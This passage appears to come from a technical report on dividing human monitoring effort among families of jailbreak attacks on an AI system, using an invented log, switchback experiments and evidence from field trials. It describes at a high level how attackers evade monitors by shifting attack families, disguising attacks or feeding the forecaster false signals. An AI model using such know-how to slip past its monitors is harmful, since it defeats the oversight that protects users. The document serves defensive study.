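| Random, but favouring high predictions | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the revenue by about 5% and the bias by more than half. The last method, designed by Henderson and colleagues, removes the bias in principle by weighting each audit according to its probability of being chosen. But its estimates vary so much that in any one year they are typically further from the truth than those of the most biased method. Its advantage is that averaging over many rounds reduces random variation but not bias.

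For a rare family, this variation can make the weekly figures useless. Suppose the team inspects 1,000 requests a week, picks 100 of them at random from all traffic, and one request in 1,000 is an attack that uses a long conversation. The random sample will contain about five such attacks in a year, so the estimate of their rate over the year will have a standard error of 44% of the true rate. In about nine weeks out of ten, the week's sample will contain none, and even a quarter's sample has a 27% chance of containing none. The team therefore can't calculate a weekly forecast error for this family.

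The team can get a more precise estimate if it knows where these attacks occur. Suppose they are all in conversations above a certain length, which make up 2% of traffic. If half the random sample comes from those conversations, the team will find about 130 attacks in the year and the standard error will fall to about 9%. Each of these inspections represents only 1/49 as much traffic as an inspection of any other conversation, and has to be weighted accordingly. The standard errors for the other families rise by about 40%, because those estimates now rest on half as many inspections.

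*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) gives a rule for dividing such a sample when an AI system has already labelled everything and people check some of its labels. Each category should get checks in proportion to √(wA/c), where w is the category's importance, A is the variation that the AI's labels leave unexplained, and c is the resources a check takes. If one family matters nine times as much as another, each of its checks takes four times as long, and A is the same for both, it should get one and a half times as many checks. The gain over an equal division can be small. On a real survey of 68 questions, the paper's method for learning A along the way needed at most 4.5% fewer human answers for the same accuracy.

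Sampling noise also makes every forecast look worse than it is. If the true harm and the forecast are both 20 units and the audit's estimate has a standard error of 10, the measured squared error averages 100 even though the forecast is perfect. The team can correct this by splitting the random sample into two halves, estimating the harm from each, and multiplying the forecast's errors against the two estimates. Because the noise in the halves is independent, the product equals the true squared error for that family on average.

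A cruder measure of forecast error is enough if it is only used to set an algorithm's learning rate. In *Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity*, the defender never sees the forecast's true error, so it uses the squared gap between the forecast and its own noisy estimate. With K families, this squared gap averages roughly K times the true squared error, so comparing it with a rival's D_T would be misleading.

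### Testing whether attackers react

A team can't tell from old logs what attackers would have done if the defence had been different. Suppose hidden instructions had the least cover all year and every attack used them. The attackers may know no other method, or they may always choose the attack family with the least cover, and the log would be the same either way. If the team replays that log with everybody assigned to hidden instructions, it will calculate no missed harm. That is correct if the attackers know no other method, but attackers who choose the least cover would have moved to another family and got everything through.

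Weighting doesn't solve this, because weights correct for where the team looked, not for what attackers would have tried under a different allocation. The log contains the losses (f_t in Arora and colleagues' notation) only for the allocations the team used, while policy regret requires the losses after a year of some other allocation. Piet and colleagues could replay dated jailbreaks through their detectors only because they assumed that attackers weren't reacting to the detectors.

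To test that assumption, a team has to change its allocation and see what happens. It can't simply compare covered families with neglected ones, because differences between them influenced how much cover it gave each one. It can instead run a *switchback experiment*, which switches a whole system between two treatments over time. Ride-hailing companies use these experiments to test prices. The team keeps one allocation for a block of weeks, then flips a coin to choose the allocation for the next block.

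In the invented log, the team could divide weeks 1 to 48 into six pairs of four-week blocks. For each pair, it flips a coin to choose which block gives hidden instructions heavy cover, say half the effort, and the other block gives them a tenth. The team leaves out the first week of every block because attackers may still be responding to the previous one. It then counts the pairs in which attackers attempted less harm through hidden instructions under heavy cover. If cover makes no difference, the chance of this happening in all six pairs is at most 1 in 64. In the log it happens in three, which is no sign that attackers react to cover.

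That result is weaker than it sounds, because the harm from hidden instructions varies by 10 units either way from week to week. If heavy cover drove away 10 of the about 40 units, all six pairs would agree only half the time, even with exact weekly figures. If it drove away 5, they would agree 8% of the time. With a year of data, a team can therefore detect a strong reaction but can't rule out a moderate one.

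*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives a more general test for experiments that assign treatments by coin flip in separate blocks. The test needs no model of how outcomes behave, but it requires a limit on how long past treatments can affect them. It uses only stretches with the same treatment throughout, and drops the opening weeks of each. A result at the 5% level needs at least five such stretches, because four coin flips can come out in only 16 ways, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/16, or about 6%.

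*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the basic trade-off in choosing the length of a block. Switching more often gives more comparisons but leaves less time for the effects of the previous treatment to fade. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends making the time between coin flips about as long as those effects last. If attackers take four weeks to adjust, that means four-week blocks. But Liu and Zhong's test would then have to join blocks in pairs to have any usable weeks, and a pair counts only if both coin flips match. There is only an 11% chance that at least five of the six pairs in a year would count. Six eight-week blocks would be better, because all of them would count and each would have four usable weeks.

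Liu and Zhong also test how long effects last by checking whether one block's treatment is related to results well into a later block. This could help measure how long attackers remember, which the policy regret guarantees depend on. The test can only show that a proposed limit is too short. If no relationship appears, the limit may be right or there may be too little data. Liu and Zhong warn against using the same results both to choose the limit and to test for a reaction. The team should also keep the coin flips secret, since attackers who know the schedule can wait for the next block.

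The team must measure the attacks that were attempted, and measure them in the same way at every level of monitoring cover. If it counts the attacks its analysts caught, heavy cover will seem to attract attacks. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a randomised trial that solved this problem in Chile, where the government was trying to stop market vendors from selling hake during a one-month ban. Inspectors visited some groups of vendors on a regular schedule and others unpredictably, while the researchers' "mystery shoppers", posing as ordinary customers, tried to buy the fish. A monitoring team can use its random audits for the same purpose as the mystery shoppers.

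Vendors who could predict the inspections moved their sales to other days, and some hid the fish or claimed to have frozen it before the ban. Inspections reduced open sales of fresh hake by about 18 percentage points. The estimated reduction in sales in any form was 13 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish clearly from zero. A team that counts only the attacks its detector recognises could similarly conclude that it has deterred attackers who have only disguised their attacks. More frequent inspections worked less well, apparently because vendors learned the inspectors' habits sooner.

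Drivers in Rajasthan also reacted to where police set up checkpoints. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned police stations either to keep their sobriety checkpoint at the best location or to rotate it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones made no significant difference. A forecast of where to expect drunk drivers probably helped to pick the best location, but keeping the checkpoint there lost the benefit of the forecast.

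Displaced attacks are harder to trace. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,919 streets in Bogotá. The police roughly doubled patrol time on 756 of them for eight months. Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets, but the increase on any one street was tiny. The best estimate was about 1,000 more crimes in the whole city, or 2.6%, but even with so many streets the researchers couldn't rule out zero. A team with four families should therefore look first for a fall in the covered family, because the corresponding rise may be spread over the other three.

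### Choosing an approach

If the forecast's measured errors are well below those of the zero forecast and there is no sign that attackers react, the team should use an optimistic algorithm. If the errors are large, it should stop using the forecast to decide where to concentrate its effort, and should keep a minimum of cover on every family of attacks. If attackers do react, it should commit to a planned allocation that leaves them no attractive target.

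The table shows the harm missed in a year under the proportional rule, out of 5,200 units. In the first row, everybody works on the family with the highest forecast, which is the allocation that optimistic mirror descent with squared Euclidean distance produces at a high enough learning rate. In the second row, every family gets 15% of the effort, and the team uses the forecast to allocate the other 40%. The even split is the planned commitment if attackers who react can do equal harm through all four families.

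| Allocation | No reaction, forecasts as in the log | No reaction, forecast always picks the least harmful family | Every attacker picks the least covered family |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the forecast family | 2,660 | 4,680 | 5,200 |
| A 15% floor, the rest on the forecast family | 3,404 | 4,212 | 4,420 |
| Even split | 3,900 | 3,900 | 3,900 |

A team that follows a good forecast when attackers are watching misses 1,300 units more than it needed to. If it commits to the even split when nobody is watching, it misses 1,240 more than it needed to. These losses are nearly equal, so the decision depends on how much of the harm comes from attackers who react. With these numbers, following the forecast is better if they cause less than about 49% of it. The reaction test gives a rough estimate of that share, and a team that can't estimate it should consider which mistake it could more easily survive.

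The floor looks unattractive in this table, giving up 744 units when the forecast is good and saving only 468 when the forecast is as bad as possible. The proportional rule has no diminishing returns, so a floor can only average the other two rows. A floor does better under the halving rule. If the team knows that the four families will carry 20, 10, 60 and 10 units, four analysts on ciphers miss about 44, and moving one of them to hidden instructions reduces this to 37.5. A floor also provides the inspections that reveal when the forecast has gone wrong.

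Forecasts that were useful one year may not be useful the next. The best learning rate for optimistic Hedge in the log is about 2, but that rate would guarantee nothing if next year's forecasts were very bad, so the team should still let the rate fall as errors accumulate. It should also repeat the reaction test from time to time, since attackers who ignored last year's defence may react to this year's.

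### Ways the measurements can go wrong

Changes in labelling can distort the evaluation of a forecast. Suppose the team decides in week 30 that requests phrased as role-play, which it used to count as fiction, belong with hidden instructions. Recorded harm moves from one category to the other although no attacker has changed anything, and a forecast made in the old categories looks bad. Conversely, filing a new attack method under an old category can hide a real change. The team should keep the original texts so that it can relabel the whole log, and should track the growth of an "other" category. Public data need the same care. Piet and colleagues relabelled one of their sources by hand because its labels were inaccurate.

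An attacker who knows what the forecaster reads can plant false signals there, for instance by promoting a cipher tool on a forum and then attacking with fictional scenarios instead. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies defenders who try to learn an attacker's preferences from the attacker's responses. It shows that an attacker who gives false responses can usually lead the defender to its *maximin* strategy, the one with the best worst case. The defender could have calculated that strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning.

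They propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy that specifies an allocation for each thing it might learn, and choose that policy allowing for the possibility that the attacker is lying. In simulations, this did significantly better than ignoring the manipulation. A team could similarly decide beforehand how much any one source can change its allocation, and give less weight to sources that outsiders can write to. A record of small errors is not enough protection, because an attacker can send accurate signals for months and then send a false one in the week of an attack.

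In the log, the analysts and the copy of last week missed the surge in week 27 by the same amount, so that week doesn't affect the comparison between them. Yet a warning of such a surge is probably what the team most wants from its analysts. If they had predicted it in time, the team could have stopped 70 units that week instead of 10, but the bound for the whole year would have fallen by only 16 units.

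The problem is worse when one attack can do far more harm than occurs in a normal week. Suppose long conversations cause 1,000 units of harm in one week, but the team caps harm at 100 so that it can scale losses to between 0 and 1. Failing to forecast that week then adds no more to D_T than an ordinary bad week would. A team should record each forecast's worst week alongside its total error, in uncapped units of harm, and decide separately how much coverage to keep against an attack of that size.
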